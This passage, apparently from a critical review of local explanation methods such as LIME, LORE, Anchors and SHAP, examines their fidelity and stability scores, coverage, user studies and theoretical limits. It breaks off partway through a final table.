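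Recent comparisons report large improvements over LIME, and nearly all come from people testing their own methods. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) builds a neighbourhood on the decision boundary. It makes 150 slightly altered copies of x and changes each one just enough to flip f's decision. It then changes the result just enough to flip the decision back, which leaves a pair of points, one on each side of the boundary. The surrogate is a logistic regression fitted to all the pairs.

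Khadka and colleagues tested four variants of ABLE on 18 neural networks. Average fidelity, measured by R², ranged from 0.83 to 0.91 for ABLE and was 0.50 for LIME. On Covertype, a forest data set with 54 features, one variant scored 0.972 for a network on which LIME scored 0.026. The highest-scoring variants need access to the network's slopes. The variant that, like LIME, only queries f averaged 0.83.

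However, Khadka and colleagues scored each method on inputs from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's test inputs were at most 0.2 units from x, where one unit is a feature's standard deviation. LIME's were much more spread out. With 54 features, a random draw from a standard normal distribution is typically about 7 units from the average case. The scores of 0.972 and 0.026 therefore measure fit to different parts of f, and f is probably much simpler in the smaller part. ABLE may still be better than LIME, but we can't tell by how much from these figures.

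Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, avoid this by scoring every method on 50,000 inputs drawn in the same way around x. Their method, HF-LIME, samples directly from the region around x, whereas LIME samples widely and then weights the samples. HF-LIME also differs from LIME in fitting a surrogate whose slope can change at certain feature values.

HF-LIME's typical error was 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON is an earlier method that uses the same sampling but a linear surrogate. Its error was 47% lower than LIME's, so most of the improvement seems to come from the sampling and not from HF-LIME's more flexible surrogate. Shrestha and colleagues describe HF-LIME as consistently the most accurate, although LEMON beat it in 2 of 90 comparisons.

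Some of LIME's errors in these tests are suspiciously large. For a neural network trained on breast-cancer data, the typical error was 0.985 at LIME's default kernel width. A surrogate that always returned 0.5 could never be off by more than 0.5, because f's output is a probability. Least squares with an intercept can't do worse than a constant on the samples it fits, so LIME's surrogate must have been fitted to very different inputs from the ones used to score it. This mismatch is a weakness if a user wants a description of f close to x, but it means the 65% mostly measures how badly LIME's default samples represent the region around x.

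HF-LIME's accuracy is also measured for the whole surrogate, but users see a shorter summary. Shrestha and colleagues calculate a feature's contribution by combining the coefficients of all the terms that contain it. Suppose the surrogate is V-shaped in age, with a slope of −1 below 40 and +1 above it. It has two terms, each with a coefficient of 1, and adding them gives age a contribution of 2 on both sides of 40. Even if the surrogate fits perfectly, the summary doesn't show that the output falls with age until 40 and rises after that.

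Both papers test only tabular data and leave images to future work. We can learn little from their scores about explanations of language models, whose inputs and outputs are very different.

Shrestha and colleagues report that Laugel and colleagues proposed sampling near the boundary in 2018 and showed that the width of the neighbourhood has a large effect on the surrogate. No width is correct for every purpose, so a fidelity score is hard to interpret without a description of the inputs used to compute it.

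### Repeated runs and nearby inputs

LIME and LORE sample at random, so researchers also test how much an explanation changes from one run to the next. They usually compare runs using the Jaccard index, the overlap score that Garreau and Mardaoui used for lists of patches. If two explanations have four features each and share three, they contain five distinct features in total, so the index is 3/5, or 0.6.

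The LEAF study ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 100 cases, for four data sets and six kinds of classifier. Explanations were least stable for neural networks and support vector machines. On the drug-consumption data, SHAP gave the same features every time and LIME did not. That data set has 10 features, few enough for SHAP to evaluate every subset. By default, SHAP samples subsets when there are more than about 11 features. It also became unstable on the other three data sets, which had 15, 30 and 279 features, and the study concludes that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME.

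The index depends on the length of the lists. If each explanation lists 8 of 10 features, any two explanations share at least 6, so the index can't fall below 0.6 even if LIME picks features at random. Scores for long lists on data sets with few features therefore look better than they should.

Guidotti and colleagues measured how much the features in LORE's rules overlapped across 10 runs, and did the same for Anchors. For a neural network on the German credit data, LORE scored 0.69 and Anchors 0.53. For a support vector machine the scores were 0.82 and 0.32, while on COMPAS they were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.70. LORE was more stable than Anchors, but a score of 0.69 is not very high for rules with about two conditions. An applicant who asked twice for an explanation could easily receive rules that mention different parts of her application. LORE_sa later addressed this problem by merging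 several trees.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three sources of uncertainty in LIME: the random samples, settings such as the spread of the samples, and differences between cases in how sensible the model looks when explained. They ran LIME 100 times on each of two newsgroup posts to explain a classifier that separates electronics posts from cryptography posts. For one post, LIME chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. For the other, it chose words with no obvious connection to either subject.

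The classifier may really have used uninformative words for the second post, so this difference between posts doesn't necessarily reflect uncertainty in LIME. The words for the first post may not be good evidence either, because "Sternlight" looks like a surname, and Ribeiro and colleagues had warned that classifiers trained on these newsgroups pick up the names of frequent posters. An explanation can be stable and look relevant even when the model relies on something that won't help it classify new posts.

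Zhang and colleagues also present a case that they consider trustworthy. They trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants whom COMPAS had rated high risk. LIME consistently selected the same five features for both defendants, including race and age. But we would also expect the same list for both if LIME were describing the forest as a whole. Since the forest only imitates COMPAS, its use of race is at most a reason to investigate whether COMPAS uses race too.

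Other tests change x slightly instead of repeating the run. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that LIME's explanations can be stable for linear models but are not always stable for non-linear ones. Khadka and colleagues added a little noise to each case and compared the five most important features before and after. The average overlap was 0.90 to 0.93 for the variants of ABLE and 0.88 for LIME. GLIME's was 0.903, slightly higher than that of the ABLE variant that uses only queries.

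The scores behind LIME's average stability range from 0.31 for one network on Covertype to 1.00 for several others. One of the networks with a score of 1.00 predicts credit default, and LIME's fidelity for it was only 0.385. A method can easily be stable without being faithful. For example, one that always listed the same five features would be perfectly stable, whatever f did.

The two kinds of instability also mean different things. If LIME gives different explanations for the same x and the same f, LIME itself is the cause. But if x changes slightly, the correct explanation may change too. In Amoukou and Brunel's first model, moving X₆ from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the correct explanation from X₁ and X₂ to X₃ and X₄, so a method that gave the same explanation at both points would be wrong at one of them.

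### When methods disagree

Different methods often explain the same prediction with different features. For one person in the drug-consumption data, LIME and SHAP gave different sets of four most important features. For a borrower in the German credit data, LORE's rule used the credit amount, housing, other debtors and credit history. The Anchors rule used credit history and the length of the loan, so the two rules shared only credit history.

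Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. LIME measures how f's output changes around x, while SHAP compares x with background values, such as the average case, so a feature can matter a lot in one comparison and little in the other. Two different rules can also both be true, because f may give the same decision to everyone who meets either rule's conditions.

A borrower normally sees only one explanation, so whoever chooses the method influences which reasons she hears. A bank could choose a method whose explanation leaves out an embarrassing feature, without changing its model or saying anything false about the surrogate. To find out whether two methods contradict each other, she would need to use each explanation to predict the model's decision on the same changed application, then run the model on it.

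### Unrealistic samples

LIME and LORE can generate impossible applicants, such as the 22-year-old with forty years in the same job, and these affect both the explanations and their scores. The bank's model still returns an output for such a person, but its training gives no reason to expect that output to be right. LIME and LORE fit the surrogate to these outputs as well as to those for realistic applicants, so the impossible applicants can change its weights or rules.

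The LEAF paper lists this as a limitation of local fidelity. If the scoring inputs are also unrealistic, a surrogate can score well by matching f on inputs that no real loan applicant would have. It can also score badly because f behaves strangely on those inputs, even if it describes f's predictions for real applicants quite well.

Whether this is a fault depends on the user's question. An engineer who wants to know how f responds to any input should include strange ones, because f's responses to them are part of its behaviour. The strange inputs are mostly noise for an applicant who wants to know what f predicts for people like her.

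Tests that remove features have a related problem. On real data sets, Amoukou and Brunel set the features that a method ranks highest to zero and measured how much the model's predictive performance dropped. A large drop is supposed to show that the method found the important features. But if zero is an unusual value, or is unusual in combination with the other features, part of the drop may come from giving the model an input unlike its training data.

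More realistic samples have mixed effects. CALIME generates samples that respect the causal relationships between features. In Khadka and colleagues' tests, it had higher average fidelity than LIME (0.61 against 0.50), though each method again used its own neighbourhood. Its explanations were much less stable, with an overlap of 0.44 against LIME's 0.88. CALIME also needs a reference data set to work out the causal relationships, and it took about a minute per explanation, compared with a fraction of a second for LIME.

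Using only real cases avoids creating impossible people but leaves too few inputs near the decision boundary. When Guidotti and colleagues fitted trees to the 100 real cases closest to x, the black box's prediction matched the tree's for only 35% of the counterfactual instances, a far lower share than with LORE's artificial neighbours.

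## Whether explanations carry over to other inputs and other people's judgements

A loan officer who has read one applicant's explanation will probably use it to guess what the model will do with the next applicant. This works only if the explanation applies to both of them, so she needs to know its coverage, the share of inputs to which it applies. A LIME explanation lists features and weights but not coverage, so a reader can't tell how far from the explained input the weights still hold.

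*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) shows that a LIME explanation can be accurate near its own input and still mislead someone who applies it to another. Its example is a neural network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. When a review calls a film "not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight. A reader might then expect "not" to help a review that calls a film "not good", but it doesn't. Knowing the kernel LIME uses to define "near" wouldn't help much, since few people can work out a distance over ten features in their heads.

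### Rules with explicit conditions

The alternative in the 2018 paper is the anchor, a rule that is nearly sufficient for the prediction. For the first review, it is "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive". Two numbers describe an anchor A:

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A's conditions)

coverage(A) = P(z meets A's conditions)

Here z is a random variation on x. For text, the method replaces words outside the rule with similar ones, and for tables it takes the features outside the rule from a real case. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time until the precision is at least 0.95 with high confidence. Among the rules that pass, the method selects the one with the highest coverage. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default code for text looks for the shortest anchor instead, because short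 rules tend to cover more.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) points out that readers can easily check whether an anchor applies to a new case. If the case fails any of the anchor's conditions, the anchor does not apply to it.

However, many anchors apply to very few cases. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested, and the average anchor covered 1.1% of the test cases. For a logistic regression on loan data, the figure was 28.6%. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) reports relatively high coverage for decision trees and random forests, but not for LightGBM, a more complex model. *MaNtLE* (2023) also notes that Anchors often reduces coverage to get high precision.

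Anchors carry over to other inputs least well for cases near the decision boundary. One person in the Adult data had a 0.57 predicted probability of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor needed conditions on nine of his 12 features, so it covers almost nobody else. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases.

LORE's rules also have explicit conditions, but they are certain to hold only for the tree. Guidotti and colleagues measured coverage as the share of test cases that meet a rule's conditions, and report that LORE's coverage was consistently higher than that of Anchors, with similar precision. However, they measured precision on the artificial neighbours and coverage on the real test cases, so the precision score doesn't show whether f's predictions for the people in those test cases match the rule's.

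### What people do with LIME weights on new cases

Ribeiro and colleagues first simulated a naive user who applies LIME's surrogate to every new case, however different it is from x. On three tabular data sets, this user predicted the model's output correctly for 66% to 81% of cases, depending on the data and the model. Predictions from anchors were correct for 93% to almost 100% of the cases the anchors covered.

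They also simulated a more careful user, who relies on the surrogate only when its predicted probability is above a threshold. When they tuned the threshold so that LIME was as precise as the anchors, neither method consistently covered more cases. A real user couldn't do this, because the tuning used the test answers and the right threshold varied from 67% to 91%.

They then tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For the tabular tasks, each student looked at ten predictions, guessed the model's output for ten new cases, saw one explanation, and guessed again for another ten. Each student then saw a second explanation and made a third set of guesses. Two other tasks used a model that answers questions about a photograph. Students could always choose "I don't know", and Ribeiro and colleagues calculated precision only over the questions the students answered.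 Each cell of the table gives precision, then the share of questions answered.

| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 55% / 80% | 68% / 89% | 100% / 43% |
| Rearrest | 83% / 64% | 98% / 55% | 98% / 25% |
| First photograph | 62% / 40% | 58% / 72% | 93% / 32% |
| Second photograph | 68% / 31% | 76% / 54% | 99% / 27% |

The result for the first photograph is the most worrying for LIME. Students who saw a LIME explanation answered far more questions than before but were slightly less accurate, so the explanation seems to have made them more confident without improving their predictions. On the rearrest data, one LIME explanation was as good as an anchor for precision, but adding a second lowered precision from 98% to 73%. On the income data, a second LIME explanation raised precision from 68% to 90%, while a second anchor lowered it from 100%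 to 87%. Some of these differences are probably noise, because there were so few students.

The share of cases that students predicted also matters, not just their precision. Multiplying the two numbers in each cell shows that students with a LIME explanation predicted about 61% of all the income cases correctly and 28% incorrectly, while students with an anchor predicted 43% correctly and none incorrectly. Anchors are better when avoiding wrong guesses matters most, but someone who has to guess every time might prefer LIME.

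### When a surrogate holds for the next real case

*A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) examines when a surrogate that fits the data used to build it will also fit new data. This is a minor issue for LIME, because users can draw more samples and label them with f. It is a serious issue for methods such as MAPLE, which fit every surrogate to the same fixed set of real cases and give more weight to those near the instance x. If only three real applicants resemble x, a surrogate can fit all three by chance.

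Their measure of error is called mirrored neighbourhood fidelity (MNF), and lower is better despite the name:

MNF = average over real cases x, and over points x′ near x, of (f(x) − g′(x))²

where g′ is the surrogate fitted for x′. In the bank's case, this means taking a real applicant, borrowing the explanation of somebody similar, and checking how wrong it is about her. That is nearly what the loan officer does. Their theorem states that, with high probability,

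MNF on new cases ≤ MNF on the m cases used for fitting + O(ρ · R · ln m)

R measures how easily the simple models can fit random noise, and typically shrinks like 1/√m. ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap, from 1 if they all coincide to √m if no two overlap. With m = 10,000 cases, and ignoring constants and the logarithm, the product ρR can range from 0.01 to 1, and the bound is useless at the upper end.

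Li and colleagues advise against shrinking neighbourhoods too far, because very narrow ones hardly overlap. This conflicts with the usual reason for narrowing them, that f is simpler in a small region. When Li and colleagues explained neural networks on several tabular data sets, widening the neighbourhood steadily raised the error on the fitting cases, but over some range it lowered the error on new ones.

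The theorem bounds an average over all cases, so the explanation for any one applicant can still be bad. It also assumes that separate data determined f and the neighbourhoods. For images, practical neighbourhoods may have almost no overlap, and then the bound is trivial.

LIME can generate unlimited samples, but that doesn't solve the loan officer's problem either. More samples only ensure that the surrogate fits other inputs of the kind LIME generates as well as a linear model can. Li and colleagues point out that the usual neighbourhoods ignore how features depend on each other, so the surrogate may use its limited flexibility to fit f where no real cases occur.

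### Building a global picture from local explanations

If one explanation covers little, a user can look at several. In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues propose SP-LIME (submodular pick LIME), which chooses B explanations for a user who only has time for that many.

SP-LIME first runs LIME on every instance in a data set and puts the absolute values of the weights in a table W, with a row for each instance and a column for each feature. The importance of feature j is the square root of its column's total:

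Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

The coverage of a set V of instances is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ · [some instance i in V has Wᵢⱼ > 0]

The bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. "Coverage" here means the features shown, not the share of inputs an explanation applies to.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so SP-LIME greedily adds the instance that raises c(V) the most at each step. Suppose the importances are 9 for job, 5 for amount, 4 for age and 1 for car. Ana's explanation uses job and amount, Ben's uses job and age, and Cara's uses age and car. SP-LIME picks Ana first because she scores 14. Ben would score 13 on his own, but Ana's explanation already covers job, so he adds only 4 for age. Cara adds 5 for age and car, so SP-LIME picks her next. This greedy method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of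 the best possible score.

The gain is that the user doesn't waste time on ten explanations that all mention the same words. But the guarantee only concerns the score c(V), and a set of explanations can have a high score and still give a poor picture of f:

- Absolute values hide the direction of an effect. If youth counts against one applicant and in favour of another, showing either of them covers age.
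- Rare features come last. A feature with a weight of 0.5 in a single explanation has an importance of 0.7, while one with a weight of 0.1 in 900 explanations has an importance of 9.5. A small budget may run out before SP-LIME reaches a feature that decides a few cases completely.
- A feature that LIME wrongly gives a weight of zero everywhere has no importance at all.

Images pose a further difficulty because patch 7 in one photograph has nothing to do with patch 7 in another. Ribeiro and colleagues left the choice of images to future work.

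With anchors, the pick step can count inputs directly. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the anchors that together cover as many validation cases as possible, and report that ten could cover about half. Using an earlier version of the method in *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) found two rules that covered 65% of the Adult data with high precision, although the model consisted of 400 trees. They acknowledge, however, that the model was simple over much of the input space. The uncovered cases are likely to include the difficult ones near the boundary, where anchors are long.

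GLocalX, a later method from the group behind LORE, merges local rules into a smaller set that describes the whole model. Guidotti and colleagues had suggested this as future work in 2018. Merged rules are more convenient than a selection of examples because the reader doesn't have to do the generalising, but merging can produce a claim that no local explanation supported. Suppose one rule predicts refusal for people aged 25 or less who want more than 5,000, and another for people aged 30 or less who want more than 8,000. A merged rule might predict refusal for everyone aged 30 or less who wants more than 5,000. That would include a 28-year-old who wants 6,000, even though neither original rule applies to him.

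Testing a merged rule on more data would probably reveal a mistake about 28-year-olds if the data contained enough of them. Neither approach can describe a region if we had no instances from it to explain.

### Choosing and repairing a classifier

An imperfect surrogate can still help people make better decisions, so Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME with people. In one experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, chose between two classifiers that separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The researchers trained one on the original newsgroup posts and the other on the same posts after removing many words that wouldn't generalise. The new web pages in the table include 819 for each subject.

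| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone judging by the held-out posts would choose the original classifier, which is only slightly better than a coin toss on the new pages. The workers saw six documents, with each classifier's explanation of up to six words shown side by side. Each combination of explanation method and way of choosing documents had 100 workers. Most workers in every combination picked the cleaned classifier, and they did so most often with LIME explanations of documents chosen by SP-LIME.

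This is a good result, because these workers knew something about religion but little about machine learning. But every group saw some kind of explanation, and the greedy method that LIME beat also helped people choose correctly. The task also suited word lists, because the original classifier's fault was that it used words like "Posting" and "Host", which anyone can see have nothing to do with religion.

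In a second experiment, workers marked words for deletion from the worse classifier, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without them. Ten workers did the first round, and two more rounds with new workers produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know about these pages. The three rounds leading to each final classifier took about 11 minutes of work in total and removed an average of 200 words when SP-LIME chose the documents, or 157 when they were chosen at random. I would give this study more weight than the others in the LIME paper because it measured improvement in the classifier rather than people's opinions of it.

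### The husky test

In the best-known study of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies didn't. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, all correct except for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

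| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, and LIME probably caused most of it. We can't tell how much, because no control group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Asking students the same question twice hints that their first answer missed something, and 12 of them had already thought of snow from the photographs alone.

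The test also included no good classifier, so the fall from 10 to 3 could reflect general suspicion rather than an ability to spot bad models. Students might also have lost trust in a sound model after seeing which patches it used. The newsgroup experiment is better here because the workers had to tell a better model from a worse one.

### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a stricter test of whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. They criticise the Anchors study for letting participants do well by guessing the true answer, since a good model is usually right. They also object that participants could skip questions, which favours explanations that apply to very few cases.

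Hase and Bansal therefore made the model wrong on half of the test cases and required an answer to every question. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. There were two kinds of test:

- In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They studied the same 16 examples again with explanations, and repeated the predictions.
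- In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the output for an edited version of the input. They then did this again with an explanation of the original output.

Both designs measure the improvement over the same person's earlier score on the same questions. The next table combines the two tests.

| Method | Change on tabular data (points) | Change on text (points) |
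|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 |

Before seeing explanations, students were right about 71% of the time on tabular data and 63% on text. Of the ten combinations of method and data, only LIME on tabular data showed a statistically significant improvement. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 20 points, so the true effect could be small. With ten comparisons, one result with p = 0.014 isn't conclusive, and each combination had only a few students.

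Hase and Bansal's tabular task used the Adult data and the same kind of neural network as the Anchors study, where students who saw an anchor had perfect precision. The two results are compatible because an anchor helps only with cases that meet its conditions, and their students also had to answer questions where it didn't apply.

One example shows how LIME can fail on text. The model gave a positive label to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", but a negative one when three of the words were replaced with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". LIME had listed the replaced words among its five, but gave each a weight below 0.04, with a baseline of 0.91. A student who trusted the weights would have expected the label to stay the same. The edited sentence is strange English, though, and people may care more about how a model handles sentences that somebody might write.

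The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME had the highest average rating for both kinds of data, even though it had hardly helped with text. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. Their intervals are wide enough to allow a modest link, but asking people whether they like an explanation is not a substitute for testing whether it helps them.

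In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts gave their opinions of explanations, including LORE's. Those opinions help us judge whether an explanation would satisfy people or a legal requirement, but they don't show whether someone who has read a LORE rule can predict the next decision.

### Suspected and unsuspected faults

The students in the husky test only had to notice snow in photographs full of it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies a harder situation, in which the user doesn't know what spurious signal to look for. A spurious signal is something in the training data that predicts the label but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray.

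They trained image classifiers to rely on one of three signals: a text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned the signal, they added it to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to the associated class. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

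They then compared explanations from the two kinds of model. When an image contained a visible signal such as the tag, the tested methods that score parts of the input could identify it, but they did worse with the blur. When the images didn't contain the signal, none of the methods could reliably distinguish a spurious model from a normal one. The scoring methods also appeared to show dependence on signals that the model ignored.

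In their user study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers told only one group about possible spurious signals. No explanation method helped the uninformed group detect that the classifier relied on such a signal. Even in the informed group, the researchers found evidence of a benefit only for a method that tests a concept named in advance, and only when the signal was visible.

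Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or LORE, and their findings may not all carry over. False alarms may be less of a problem for LIME, since a feature that doesn't affect f's output should get a weight near zero, apart from sampling noise. The missing signal is just as much of a problem. LIME only removes parts of x, so its explanation can't include a tag that isn't in the picture. If 1% of X-rays have the tag, someone who inspects ten at random has about a 90% chance of seeing none, and all ten explanations could then be perfectly accurate without revealing the tag's effect on f.

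Even if an image contains the signal, the interpretable representation may have no part that corresponds to it, as when a blurred background spreads over many patches. The user also has to recognise the signal as a fault. A highlighted patch of snow looks wrong to anyone who knows what a wolf is, but a highlighted patch of bone could be a real symptom or a scanner artefact.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and proposes a different way to score explanation methods when the signal is unknown. According to its full title, some post hoc explanations "may be effective" for detecting such signals. However, a computed score can reflect differences that a person wouldn't notice, so a good score would still need a user study to back it up.

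A person who already suspects a fault is in a much better position. She can choose images that contain the tag and look at the weight of that patch. She can also skip the explanation method, add the tag to other images and count how often the prediction changes, as Adebayo and colleagues did to check their own models. This tests f directly, without a kernel or a surrogate.

LIME is more useful for suggesting what to test. It can reveal a fault nobody suspected if the signal is common, corresponds to a part of the input that LIME can remove, and looks out of place to the reader. The word "Posting" in the newsgroup posts met all three conditions. A patient's ID number would meet them too, because every record has one.

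## Why local explanations leave the model undetermined

An accurate LIME weight or LORE rule can fit models that differ in almost every other way. It leaves out information about f's outputs outside the neighbourhood, the model's internal computation, and the training that produced the model. Taking more samples helps only with the outputs.

### From the neighbourhood to the whole function

Suppose a model with one input returns f(x) = x. A second model also returns x for inputs up to 1, but returns 2 − x for larger inputs. We explain both at x = 0, using a method that samples only between −1 and 1. The models agree on every sample, so the method fits the same line to both, with a slope of 1 and a perfect R². At x = 3, however, the first model returns 3 and the second returns −1.

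Local fidelity can't distinguish the two models, because the surrogate makes no errors on either model's samples. The second model is also realistic. Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. As Amoukou and Brunel note, such a network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. A surrogate that perfectly recovers the line in one region gives no information about the slope in the next.

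Explanations also lose information inside the neighbourhood. A text with 20 different words has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns of present and absent words, and f can give each pattern a different score. LIME's linear surrogate keeps at most 21 numbers, one weight per word and an intercept, so many different models must share an explanation. This table uses the "not good" review to show how different those models can be, starting with the model from the earlier example.

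| Version of the review | First model | Second model | Surrogate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 0.200 | 0.450 | 0.325 |
| Without "not" | 0.900 | 0.650 | 0.775 |
| Without "good" | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.175 |
| Neither word | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.625 |

With equal sample weights, the second model gets the same feature weights and R² as the first. But deleting "good" from the full review raises the first model's score by 0.1 and lowers the second model's by 0.4.

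A narrow kernel would distinguish these two models, because LIME's coefficients would then approach the effects of deleting single words. But for a 20-word text, the original and its 20 single-word deletions are only 21 of the 1,048,576 possible deletion patterns, and the model's scores on the rest remain undetermined.

### From the function to the computation

Suppose a method could record f's output for every possible input. It still couldn't tell us how f computes those outputs. Exclusive-or, a function of two inputs that are each 0 or 1, returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here are two programs for it:

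- The logical program works out "a or b" and "a and b", and returns 1 if the first is true and the second is false.
- The arithmetic program returns a + b − 2ab.

The two programs agree on all four possible inputs. LIME and LORE work from the instance, some reference data, their own random draws and the outputs they get back. If all of these are the same, the explanation is the same. This is true of any method that only queries f, however good its surrogate. Guidotti and colleagues disregard the internals on purpose so that LORE can explain any classifier, but as a result LORE can't distinguish the two programs.

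The difference matters once somebody modifies the model or part of it breaks. Suppose a fault fixes "a and b" at false in the logical program, and the product ab at 0 in the arithmetic one. For the input (1, 1), the logical program now returns 1 and the arithmetic program returns 2. We could not have predicted this from any set of queries to the intact programs. We would have to find the intermediate values inside the programs, change one and observe the output.

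Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do this with neural networks. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, where the count restarts at 0 after 112. The network represents the numbers with sines and cosines and combines them using trigonometric identities, which turns addition into rotation around a circle. The researchers worked this out from the weights and internal activations, and tested it by removing particular frequencies from the computation. An ordinary program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder would return the same answers, so LIME and LORE could not distinguish it from the network. The study provides good evidence about structure, but only for a tiny network with a simple task.

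A similar problem arises when scientists use a model's explanations to learn about the world. Oh (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations*, points out that reliability measures how well the model's predictions match real outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model works the way the phenomenon does. A model can predict a disease very well in a way that has little to do with the disease's biology. Oh accepts that explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided that other evidence corroborates them.

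### From the computation to its origin

Even a complete account of what a model computes doesn't explain why it computes that. Suppose the bank's model refuses unemployed applicants aged 25 or less. Young borrowers may really have defaulted more often. Earlier loan officers may have disliked lending to them, and the bank trained the model to copy the officers. Or a data-entry error may have recorded the age of many defaulters as 18. Each of these histories could produce the same f, and so the same LIME weights and LORE rules, but the bank should respond to them differently.

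LIME and LORE use data to generate their artificial inputs, but neither examines the training labels or the training run. In the newsgroup example, LIME identified the word "Posting", but Ribeiro and colleagues had to count the training posts to find out why the classifier had learned it.

Chance in training also affects which features a model relies on. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns collinear features, which carry nearly the same information. Suppose age and length of employment are almost interchangeable in the bank's data. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on age, and another an equally accurate model that relies mostly on length of employment. A faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each model, a stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other. No ranking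 can therefore be faithful, stable and complete at once.

LIME and LORE avoid the contradiction because they explain only the model they query, so their explanations may change after retraining. But an applicant who learns that her age counted against her can't conclude that the bank's data favoured age over employment, because another training run on the same data might have produced a model that relied on employment instead.

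### When an explanation is informative

How much we can learn about the rest of f from a local explanation depends on what we already know about f. If we knew that f was a straight line, we could calculate its value at x = 3 from its value and slope at x = 0. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* builds a theory on this idea.

It starts with a class F of functions that f could be, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of tests. Once we see the prediction f(x), we can discard every function in F that gives x a different output. The functions that remain form the set F_predict. Once we see the explanation, we can also discard the functions that would have received a different explanation, which leaves F_explain. The explanation is informative if F_explain is less complex than F_predict.

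The paper measures complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels, which is called its Rademacher complexity. We draw n inputs z₁, …, zₙ and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. We then find the function h in the set that matches these labels best, and average its score over many repetitions:

Rₙ(F) = E[ sup over h in F of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ · h(zᵢ) ]

Here σᵢ is the label of zᵢ, and "sup" is in effect the highest score in the set. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can fit any labels has complexity 1, and a set with a single function has complexity 0. A set that contains only the constant functions +1 and −1 has complexity 0.5 for n = 2, since the two labels agree half the time.

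An explanation can rule out a few functions without reducing the complexity. For example, a decision tree's gradient is zero at a typical x. Knowing this rules out trees with a boundary exactly at x, but shifting such a boundary slightly gives a tree that fits the random labels just as well. An explanation can also be perfectly faithful and teach us nothing, as when it only repeats f(x).

The main result for gradients is that they are uninformative if f could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. The proof takes any function h in F_predict and builds another one that belongs to F_explain:

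1. Draw a small ball around x that contains none of the n test inputs. This is possible because a randomly drawn input almost never equals x.
2. Inside half the radius of the ball, replace h with f.
3. Outside the ball, leave h unchanged.
4. Join the two parts smoothly.

The new function has f's gradient at x and h's value at every test input. F_explain can therefore fit random labels just as well as F_predict can, so the explanation hasn't reduced the complexity.

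SHAP uses f's outputs over much more of the input space, but it still leaves the model undetermined. Its values at x depend only on f's overall average and its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A tree of unlimited depth can fit the random labels inside tiny boxes that avoid those inputs and still have the required average. The table summarises the results for the main types of explanation.

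| Explanation | Uninformative if f could be | Informative if f must be |
|---|---|---|
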